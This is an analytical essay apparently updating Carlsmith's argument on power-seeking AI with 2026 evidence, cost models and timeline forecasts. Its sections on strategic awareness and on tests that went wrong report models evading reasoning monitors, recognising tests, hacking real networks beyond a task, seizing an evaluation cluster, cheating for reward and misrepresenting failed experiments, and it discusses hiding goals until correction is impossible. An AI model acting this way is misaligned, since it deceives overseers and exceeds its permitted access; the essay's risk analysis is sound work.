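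In office work, checking can cost far more than the AI does. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, put the average cost of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at $7.63 per task on one set of tests. Suppose a company pays that much for each attempt at a market report, half the attempts are good enough, and an editor who earns $60 an hour takes half an hour to check each one. She checks two attempts for every success, so an acceptable report costs:

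$7.63 ÷ 0.5 + 2 × $30 = about $75

If she could write the report herself in an hour, for $60, the company should let her do it, because even a free model would only break even. But if 90% of the model's attempts were good enough, the cost of using it would fall to about $42. For this kind of work, a more reliable model would save much more than a cheaper one.

Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of well-specified tasks at less than 1% of the cost. By the same reasoning, if failed tasks could be run again, an employer would save money as long as checking an attempt took less than about 70% of the time needed to do the work. But many real tasks are not well specified, and someone has to spend time specifying them.

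A system can fail this test and still be financially feasible. A government might pay far more for an AI system than for human work if the system could do something no human could, such as win a war in a week.

### Carlsmith's estimate in 2021

In April 2021, Carlsmith put the probability that APS systems would be possible and financially feasible before 2070 at about 65%. He said he would not spend much time on the question, and gave three pieces of evidence:

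- Cotra's model, which compared the computing done by a human brain with trends in machine learning, gave more than 65% to transformative AI by 2070.
- Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a median of 54% to machines matching human intelligence by 2040. Their median date for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence was 2038.
- AI experts surveyed in 2017 gave a median of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording, to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. But they gave only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labour by then.

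None of these forecasts was about APS systems. Cotra's was about AI that could make the economy grow ten times as fast, and the others were about machines that match or beat people at nearly everything, which is more than Carlsmith required. An APS system could therefore arrive years earlier. The survey answers also contradict each other, since machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably replace all workers. Carlsmith noticed this and gave the numbers little weight. He could imagine a probability somewhat lower than 65%, but thought that less than 10% would be "weirdly confident".

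He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right. His main arguments do not depend on the date. In a May 2022 note, he raised his estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe but gave no new figure for the first premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that he restated the six premises in 2025 and kept the 2070 date. The 65% estimate is therefore more than five years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

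### Do the systems of late 2026 qualify?

In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Current systems have both, and the main doubt is now whether they have advanced capability.

#### Advanced capability

To meet this condition, a system has to beat the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power, such as research or hacking, and automate those tasks almost fully.

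AI now does some parts of science better than anyone. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. But proving a theorem gives little power over anyone, and it is only one part of research. Scientists also have to choose questions, run experiments and notice when a result is wrong.

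AI is much less reliable at these other parts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six leading models tasks from its own work and graded them as it would grade an employee, and none met the standard (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from an earlier round of the same project, gave the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, an average score of 65%. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a scientist who published that result without checking it would have published something false.

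Models that score 65% may have earned their points on the easier parts of the test, so the score does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to replacing Epoch's staff. But progress can also be sudden. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

AI companies already get a lot of help from AI in their own research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Doubling the pace of research is a very large effect, but people could still be doing essential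 parts of the work.

Hacking is the strongest candidate for near-full automation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the Zero Energy network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

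Carlsmith requires only some set of powerful tasks, so hacking alone might be enough. A strict reader would first want to see AI outperform the best human hackers against active defenders. Carlsmith personally prefers a stricter threshold, under which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Epoch results show that current AI does not meet it.

#### Agentic planning

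Current systems can make and carry out plans. In one experiment, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. For eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which are copies working on parts of the job. The resulting system started up on a laptop and had its own windows, login screen and installer, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Carlsmith allows an APS system to consist of many smaller ones, so it doesn't matter that no single copy did all the work.

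The models can also plan work outside software development. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. To write the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 cities and counties. This doesn't show that the business could make money, but the work required a long series of steps towards a goal, which is all Carlsmith means by planning.

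#### Strategic awareness

This condition requires a system to understand what it would gain from more power, and to plan accordingly. Carlsmith doubted in 2021 that language models could remain ignorant of their situation, because they learn from huge amounts of text about people, computers and AI.

There is good evidence that current models understand part of it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These passages appear in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

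A model that can detect when people are watching and hide its reasoning from them has some of what it would need to avoid being corrected, even if it does not understand how to gain power. These abilities also make other safety tests less trustworthy, because a model might behave well only in situations it identifies as tests.

The AI systems of late 2026 therefore meet Carlsmith's condition on planning and probably the one on strategic awareness. They may meet his advanced-capability condition in hacking, but not yet in research or most other work.

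### Why a capable system might not seek power

An APS system is able to seek power, but the definition does not require it to. Carlsmith does not assume that such a system has long-term goals, or any goals when it has not been given a task. It could also be built to stop and ask people for guidance in situations its designers had not foreseen.

The usual reason to expect power-seeking is that power is useful for almost any goal. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting lists. The system could do this faster if it controlled the budget and the staff rota, and could not do it at all if someone switched it off. It might therefore try to get control and avoid being switched off, even if it valued neither for its own sake. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to stop people from cleaning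 it up.

Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that this reasoning runs together three claims of very different strength:

1. Power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals.
2. Many kinds of agent would therefore try to get power.
3. Many would try to get so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Carlsmith's argument needs the third claim, but the usefulness of power supports only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks theorems about power, such as those of Turner and colleagues, don't establish the third claim either.

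One reply is that AI systems may not share these scruples, because training can give them the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that this happens. In one simulation, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

But Thorstad points out that slightly wrong goals are not enough to make a system disempower humanity. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be harmless. To be dangerous in this way, a system would have to care far too little about human control, or care so much about something else that it would sacrifice that control. The agents with the tomatoes and the keys were also very simple. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a much more capable model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent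 computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad is right that the third claim needs its own argument, but his conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence against that claim, because knowing that something is wrong does not stop everyone from doing it. Better evidence would come from looking at what models do when breaking the rules would help them succeed.

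According to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, even though they can presumably explain why cheating is wrong.

### What AI systems have done in tests

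The most striking evidence from 2026 comes from tests that went wrong. In one, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access, as was normal in its hacking tests at the time, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

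Other Claude models broke into real companies' systems in four earlier incidents. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the real internet. Carlsmith distinguishes problems with a system's objectives from problems with its beliefs. For example, a system that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because of a wrong prediction has a problem with its beliefs. The Claude models may have made the same kind of mistake if they attacked real companies because they believed the companies were fictional.

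This excuse is weaker in AISI's test, where the internet access was deliberate. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents of this kind came from the faulty setup rather than misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity to find out how common such behaviour was. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, although a company that uses its own model to look for that model's misconduct may miss some of it. An earlier search found only three of the four because it overlooked a set of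 records.

In the most worrying case, known as the Hugging Face hack, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the group of computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

These cases support Thorstad's second claim better than his third. To help with a task, the models gained access to computers they weren't meant to use, which is power-seeking on a small scale, but none of them tried to disempower humanity. All of these cases were also hacking tests, in which the goal was to break into computers, so they can't show how often a model would seek power while preparing a tax return, for example. A better experiment would give models ordinary tasks, vary how much extra power would help, and measure how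 often they took it.

### Why METR thinks the risk is still low

Anthropic concluded in its August report that its models' misalignment, meaning behaviour that comes from faulty objectives, posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. METR assessed this conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the conclusion is correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or good training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It based its review only on that report and described the review as relatively lightweight.

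METR had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier about Claude Opus 4. It thought the model could in theory have been misaligned in ways the tests did not reveal, but still considered the risk of sabotage low, partly because the model was not very capable and partly because of METR's experience with previous models.

A model that is safe because it is weak may stop being safe when it improves. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of automated research. Both reviews cover the July 2026 models, and companies have since released stronger ones.

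METR's judgement fits the evidence on Carlsmith's three conditions. Current models can plan, and they seem to understand a good deal about their situation, but they make too many mistakes in long and varied work to hold power against people trying to take it back. If they stopped making those mistakes, safety would depend on their goals and on people's ability to control them, and METR is much less confident in the evidence about both.

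### Why companies would build them anyway

Companies could have reason to build AI that could seek power even if nobody wants power-seeking AI. Carlsmith compares this to a market for wooden tables in which the cheapest wood is flammable. Manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would happily buy fireproof ones.

He gives three reasons to expect APS systems, and puts the most weight on their usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment or winning an election requires someone to predict the effects of different actions and choose between them. If AI systems could not plan this way, people would still have to do the most valuable work. Planning might also be a by-product of the cheapest way to train AI, since it may be easier to train one general system that learns new tasks quickly than to train thousands of separate ones. Finally, planning might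 develop without anyone intending it, because it helps a system do well in training.

Carlsmith also explains why people might use simpler tools instead of agents. Translating a letter or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require a plan or any understanding of power. Specialised systems may do such jobs better, as specialised workers often do in factories. Companies might also avoid agents because agents are dangerous, or because systems that plan and understand their situation might deserve moral concern. He adds that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. Many would have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of the world, for example, but the cars of 2021 managed with very little.

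The market in late 2026 partly supports the case for simpler tools. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. It costs $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), and Anthropic itself recommends a cheaper model for most tasks, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Meta sells a model for repetitive work at $0.10, one-eightieth of the price.

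But cheap tools don't necessarily replace planning systems. Meta designed its model to do routine work while a larger model plans, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Carlsmith anticipated this arrangement when he imagined automating a chief executive's job with several simple systems: one to propose plans, one to predict profits, one to judge whether a plan was legal and one to divide it into tasks. The combined system would be trying to run the company even though no single part was.

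In 2021 Carlsmith also thought that the lack of planning in existing systems might be a clue to which kinds of AI would matter most to the economy. Current systems instead suggest that AI that can plan will matter, since the leading companies compete to sell agents that can work for days without help. Competition is also making these agents cheaper. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

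If a system were built out of parts, people could keep some of the tasks, such as approving each plan before anyone acts on it. Carlsmith thought this could be a useful check, but expected pressure to remove it as people became the slowest part of the process. The affordability test shows how strong that pressure could be. In the market report example, the editor's checking accounts for $60 of the $75, so a company that wanted to cut costs would start with her, even though she is the only person who could notice that something has gone wrong.

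## How do these forecasts turn into a date for the transition?

AI systems able to take power might exist for years before they took any, or might never take it. A date for APS systems is therefore only the start of a date for a transition through lost control. Carlsmith estimated the remaining steps by giving each of his premises a probability. Multiplying the first five gives the chance that AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone by 2070:

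| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |

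Carlsmith gave 95% to the sixth premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities of all six premises gives his published figure of about 5%. A comparison with industrialisation requires only the first five premises.

His lowest probabilities are for premises 3 and 5. He thought developers might remove much of the danger by training systems not to visibly seek power, and that tests would expose many of the remaining problems unless the systems hid them. He also thought people might contain AI even after it had done $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

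He called these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, his estimate of the probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

Carlsmith's 2021 numbers give a 5.4% chance of complete disempowerment by 2070. On those numbers it probably would not happen by then, though he expected the chance to be higher for later deadlines. The estimate does not give a date for the transition.

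The 5.4% also adds little to the chance of a transformation of any kind, so someone in 2021 who decided that disempowerment alone was enough would have had little reason to change their forecast. Cotra's model gave more than 65% to transformative AI by 2070 under the growth standard. If we take her figure as 65%, including complete disempowerment would raise the chance to at most 70.4%, and would leave it at 65% if disempowerment happened only in futures that also had explosive growth.

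### If APS systems are already feasible

Some current systems come close to meeting Carlsmith's definition. If premise 1 is certain, the product becomes:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 8.3%

This update is correct only if the other four probabilities stay the same. Those probabilities are conditional on APS systems becoming feasible before 2070, but not in any particular year. Systems that became feasible in 2065 would have five years to disempower people before the deadline, while systems that became feasible in 2027 would have 43. An early date also leaves less time to learn how to make them safe. Carlsmith kept his probability for premise 3 down partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on that problem.

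One reason to lower the later probabilities is that the first systems to qualify might barely do so, by excelling at hacking while making frequent mistakes at most other work. People would have a good chance of catching such systems and could learn from the experience before stronger ones arrived.

Modest changes to the four remaining probabilities have a large effect on their product. Adding ten percentage points to each raises it from 8.3% to 17%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 3.5%.

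Carlsmith raised his estimate of catastrophe to over 10% in May 2022. Certainty about premise 1 would have raised his earlier estimate only to 7.9%. Adding the percentage point or two he had earlier suggested for power-seeking that didn't fit all six premises would still leave it just under 10%. So he must also have become more worried about at least one of the later premises, or about scenarios outside the argument.

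### The objection to multiplying many stages

A forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. People are often reluctant to give any stage a probability above 90%, and ten stages at 90% each multiply to only 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

Carlsmith accepts that the problem could affect his estimate, because it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true. Someone judging premise 4 should picture a world in which dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones and companies badly want to use them. If she pictures today's world instead, she will probably set the probability too low.

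The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false. For example, scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive, or weaker systems might seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

But he replies that using fewer stages can hide how many things have to happen. To check his result, he rewrote the argument with three premises:

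65% × 35% × 20% = about 5%

He also restated it as a series of ways things could go well, and again got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. As he admits, this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also deliberately kept his numbers consistent across the versions. Asking other people directly for the probability of the final outcome would be more informative.

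### Samotsvety's forecasts in 2022

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in prediction contests, did this in 2022. Eleven of them answered two questions about the period up to 2100:

| Question | All eleven | Five newcomers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be transformative AI? | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Will misaligned AI take over? | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |

The newcomers are members who, before joining the group, had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Each question assumes that no other catastrophe happens before the relevant AI arrives.

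The group combined the answers by dropping the highest and lowest, converting the rest to odds and taking the geometric mean. If the remaining answers were 50% and 90%, the odds would be 1 and 9, and their geometric mean would be 3, which corresponds to 75%.

The group's combined forecast was 25%, but one member thought a takeover very unlikely and another thought it nearly certain, even though most of the group had read the same report by Carlsmith.

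Dividing 25% by 81% gives 31%, and the ratio for the newcomers is 16%. Neither ratio is a forecast of how likely an AI takeover would be if transformative AI arrived, because the group answered the two questions separately and under different conditions. The ratios also don't show how often loss of control would be what made AI transformative, since AI might take over decades after a transformation that had some other cause.

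Subtracting one forecast from the other is safer than dividing them. If the chance of a transformation is 81% and the chance of a takeover is 25%, the chance of a transformation without a takeover is at least 56%. This figure is approximate because the two forecasts have different conditions, but the group evidently thought AI would probably transform the world by 2100 without taking control of it.

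Samotsvety also gave a 32% chance of AGI within twenty years and 73% by 2100. Here, AGI means AI that would change the world about as profoundly as cheap AI that could replace all human labour. The group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. That is higher than the 31% ratio, but it includes existential catastrophes from AI other than takeovers.

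### Forecasts that depend on each other

Carlsmith reasonably based his date for APS systems partly on Cotra's forecast of transformative AI. But if someone then argues that APS systems will probably be feasible by 2070, and so a transformation will probably follow, the argument is circular because its evidence includes an earlier forecast of that transformation.

If Cotra had found a mistake in her model and halved her probability, Carlsmith would presumably have lowered his too, so the two estimates are not fully independent evidence. His has some independent value because he also considered other evidence, but it is weak support for a date for transformative AI.

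Samotsvety's forecasts are not fully independent either. The group discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. The member who published the results wrote that when he deferred to others about AI risk, he gave the most weight to people such as Cotra and Carlsmith.

Forecasts based on different kinds of evidence can disagree widely. In a review of earlier work, Epoch AI reported medians of 2052 for Cotra's model, 2043 for a separate Samotsvety forecast, and after 2100 for a model by Tom Davidson that relied much less on the details of how AI works.

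### The delay between feasibility and lost control

Even if we knew when APS systems would arrive, we wouldn't know how long the delay before the transition would be. A system seeking power might need money, computing power, and people or machines to act for it. Carlsmith points out that getting some of these resources is slow and hard to hide, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars and scientific experiments need laboratories. The delay could be shorter if companies and armies had already automated their factories and weapons, because a system could then take over equipment that worked without people.

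A strong public reaction to a serious incident could lengthen the delay. Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear power, which some countries used less after several well-known accidents.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the delay matters. In the model, APS systems become feasible in 2027, 2030 or 2040, and people lose control either 3 or 15 years later, with equal chances.

| APS systems become feasible | Probability | Control lost after 3 years | Control lost after 15 years |
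|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 2030 | 2042 |
| 2030 | 40% | 2033 | 2045 |
| 2040 | 30% | 2043 | 2055 |

People lose control by 2035 only if the delay is short and feasibility comes in 2027 or 2030. The probability is:

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 35%

Knowing that APS systems would be feasible in 2027 would raise the probability only to 50%, because the delay could still be long. Knowing that the delay was 3 years would raise the probability to 70%, and knowing that it was 15 years would lower the probability to zero. In this example, the length of the delay is more useful to know than the date of feasibility, though most forecasts of AI progress are about feasibility.

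The median date for feasibility is 2030, but the probability of lost control does not reach 50% until 2042, so using the feasibility date as the date of the transition would place it twelve years too early.

The model also assumes that people always lose control in the end. Carlsmith's estimates imply only an 8.3% chance of this by 2070 once APS systems are feasible. Using that chance instead lowers the probability of lost control by 2035 from 35% to 2.9%, or from 50% to 4.2% if APS systems are certain to be feasible in 2027.

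Another simplification is to assume the same delay whenever feasibility comes. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo argued that computing power would keep accumulating if countries agreed to slow AI down. If the agreement then collapsed, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, and AI would improve faster than if they had never paused. A later start could therefore mean a shorter delay. It could also give researchers time to make the systems safe, in which case people might never lose control.

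### The date that matters for prevention

Preventing a loss of control requires acting before the point of no return. Kokotajlo said in the interview that some failures might become obvious only when it was too late to correct them. A capable system with the wrong goals could predict that people would change it if they knew, and hide those goals until people could no longer change it.

Carlsmith describes a similar possibility. A system might behave well for years after deployment because an attempt to take power would probably fail, and during that time people would see a useful product with a good record. If other AI systems later caused enough disruption, an attempt would be more likely to succeed, and the system might stop cooperating.

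In the model above, suppose people pass the point of no return halfway through each delay. There is then a 50% chance that they have passed it by 2035, and a 35% chance that they have already lost control. If feasibility in 2027 is certain, they pass it in either 2028 or 2034, so they have certainly passed it by 2035, although there is only a 50% chance that AI systems have taken control by then.

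The point of no return may also be the better date for the transition, if we date a change from when it becomes more or less inevitable. AI could then become transformative in a year when wages, elections and economic growth all looked normal.

However, people can move this date by changing what they can undo. Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until about 2040. If the deal broke down, countries would destroy the data centres they had built since it began, so that nobody could use the extra computing power to race ahead. Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

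### The latest forecasts

#### AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI companies will reach a milestone called Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's median forecast as mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as mid-2030.

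In August, AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier and published a simple way to estimate the date. It starts with how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed was itself doubling every five months, and that Automated Coder would require a twentyfold speed-up. The time remaining is:

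5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] = about 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives roughly May 2028. If AI made programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo considers about the lowest plausible figure, the wait would be 44 months, until spring 2030. So a very large mistake about how much AI speeds up programmers today would change the date by only about two years, as long as the gain keeps doubling every five months.

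That assumption is less secure. The evidence for it comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Brendan Halstead, another member of the project, suggested that growth might slow if models became more skilled faster than they became trustworthy. He gave Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had gotten 70% and nearly 90% from the project's model, but thought those figures were too confident.

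Two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates, which the project found encouraging. But the same three people chose the inputs for all the methods, and they accept that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Their forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction might not slow research inside companies, but the transition could easily come later than the project forecasts.

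#### Metaculus

Metaculus asks forecasters directly when the world will have transformative AI. In February 2026, the estimate from 169 forecasters was May 2040, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Many of the year's largest advances came after that estimate.

In a separate Metaculus question, according to Longterm Wiki, a system counts as AGI if it passes a Turing test by convincing people that it is human, shows skill in robotics, and scores highly on tests of general knowledge and programming. When OpenAI's o3 was among the leading models, the median forecast was mid-2030, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 2026 to 2039. A system could pass all these tests and still be unable to replace human workers, let alone take power from them.

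The member who published Samotsvety's forecasts gives little weight to Metaculus's forecasts about AI. He thinks the site rewards people for making quick forecasts on many questions, and guesses that fewer than 20% of the people who forecast AI there have done as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report.

#### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, using a demanding definition. A commercial system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as human workers, so it could qualify before many employers wanted to buy it.

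In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the chance of AGI is about 80% × 50% = 40% by 2050 and about 60% by 2065. By the experts' estimates, AGI therefore becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065.

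The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. In early May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours.

The institute also asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7. On average, the answers for the higher levels were:

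| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Agriculture is one of the two historical changes in Karnofsky's definition, so level 9 or above is the closest match to transformative AI. Experts gave level 9 or above a 35% chance by 2040. Electricity is one level below agriculture on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale too. Among experts who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 nine months later.

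The same experts gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of them may expect AI's impact to match that of agriculture before AI can do nearly all desk work. The comparison is rough, though, because the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, while the AGI figures are medians.

### How the definition moves the date

These forecasts cover more than twenty years, but they are about different events:

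| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would give up its programmers before its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | End of 2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | A company would give up its programmers before its AI | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | Transformative AI | May 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |

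Kokotajlo's 2028 and Metaculus's 2040 could both be right, because the first is close to a date for feasibility and the second is a date for a transformation. A twelve-year delay between them would be unsurprising if businesses adopted AI as slowly as factories adopted electricity.

The forecasts also come from different people, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the definitions. Comparing answers from the same group works better. The institute's experts gave AI a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040, and a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture. Someone who used "transformative" for the smaller change would therefore report twice the probability of someone who used it for the larger one, even if both expected the same things to happen.

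Wording had an even larger effect in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task but 2116 for the automation of every occupation, a 69-year gap that reflects the same kind of contradiction as in the 2017 survey. The change between surveys was smaller. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median in a survey published in 2018 had been 2061, 14 years later than the 2047 date.

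None of these dates is for human disempowerment. The nearest question in the institute's survey of major risks is about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI advances rapidly before 2030, and 2% if it advances slowly. People could lose all control without such a catastrophe, or go through one without any lasting loss of control. The survey's 10% threshold is also below the 15% death toll at which Muehlhauser would start to worry about a reverse industrial revolution.

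The survey also asked about democracy in the world's ten largest economies, eight of which are democracies. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight will become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a serious loss of political power, but most of the others would remain democracies, and the new rulers might still depend on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers.
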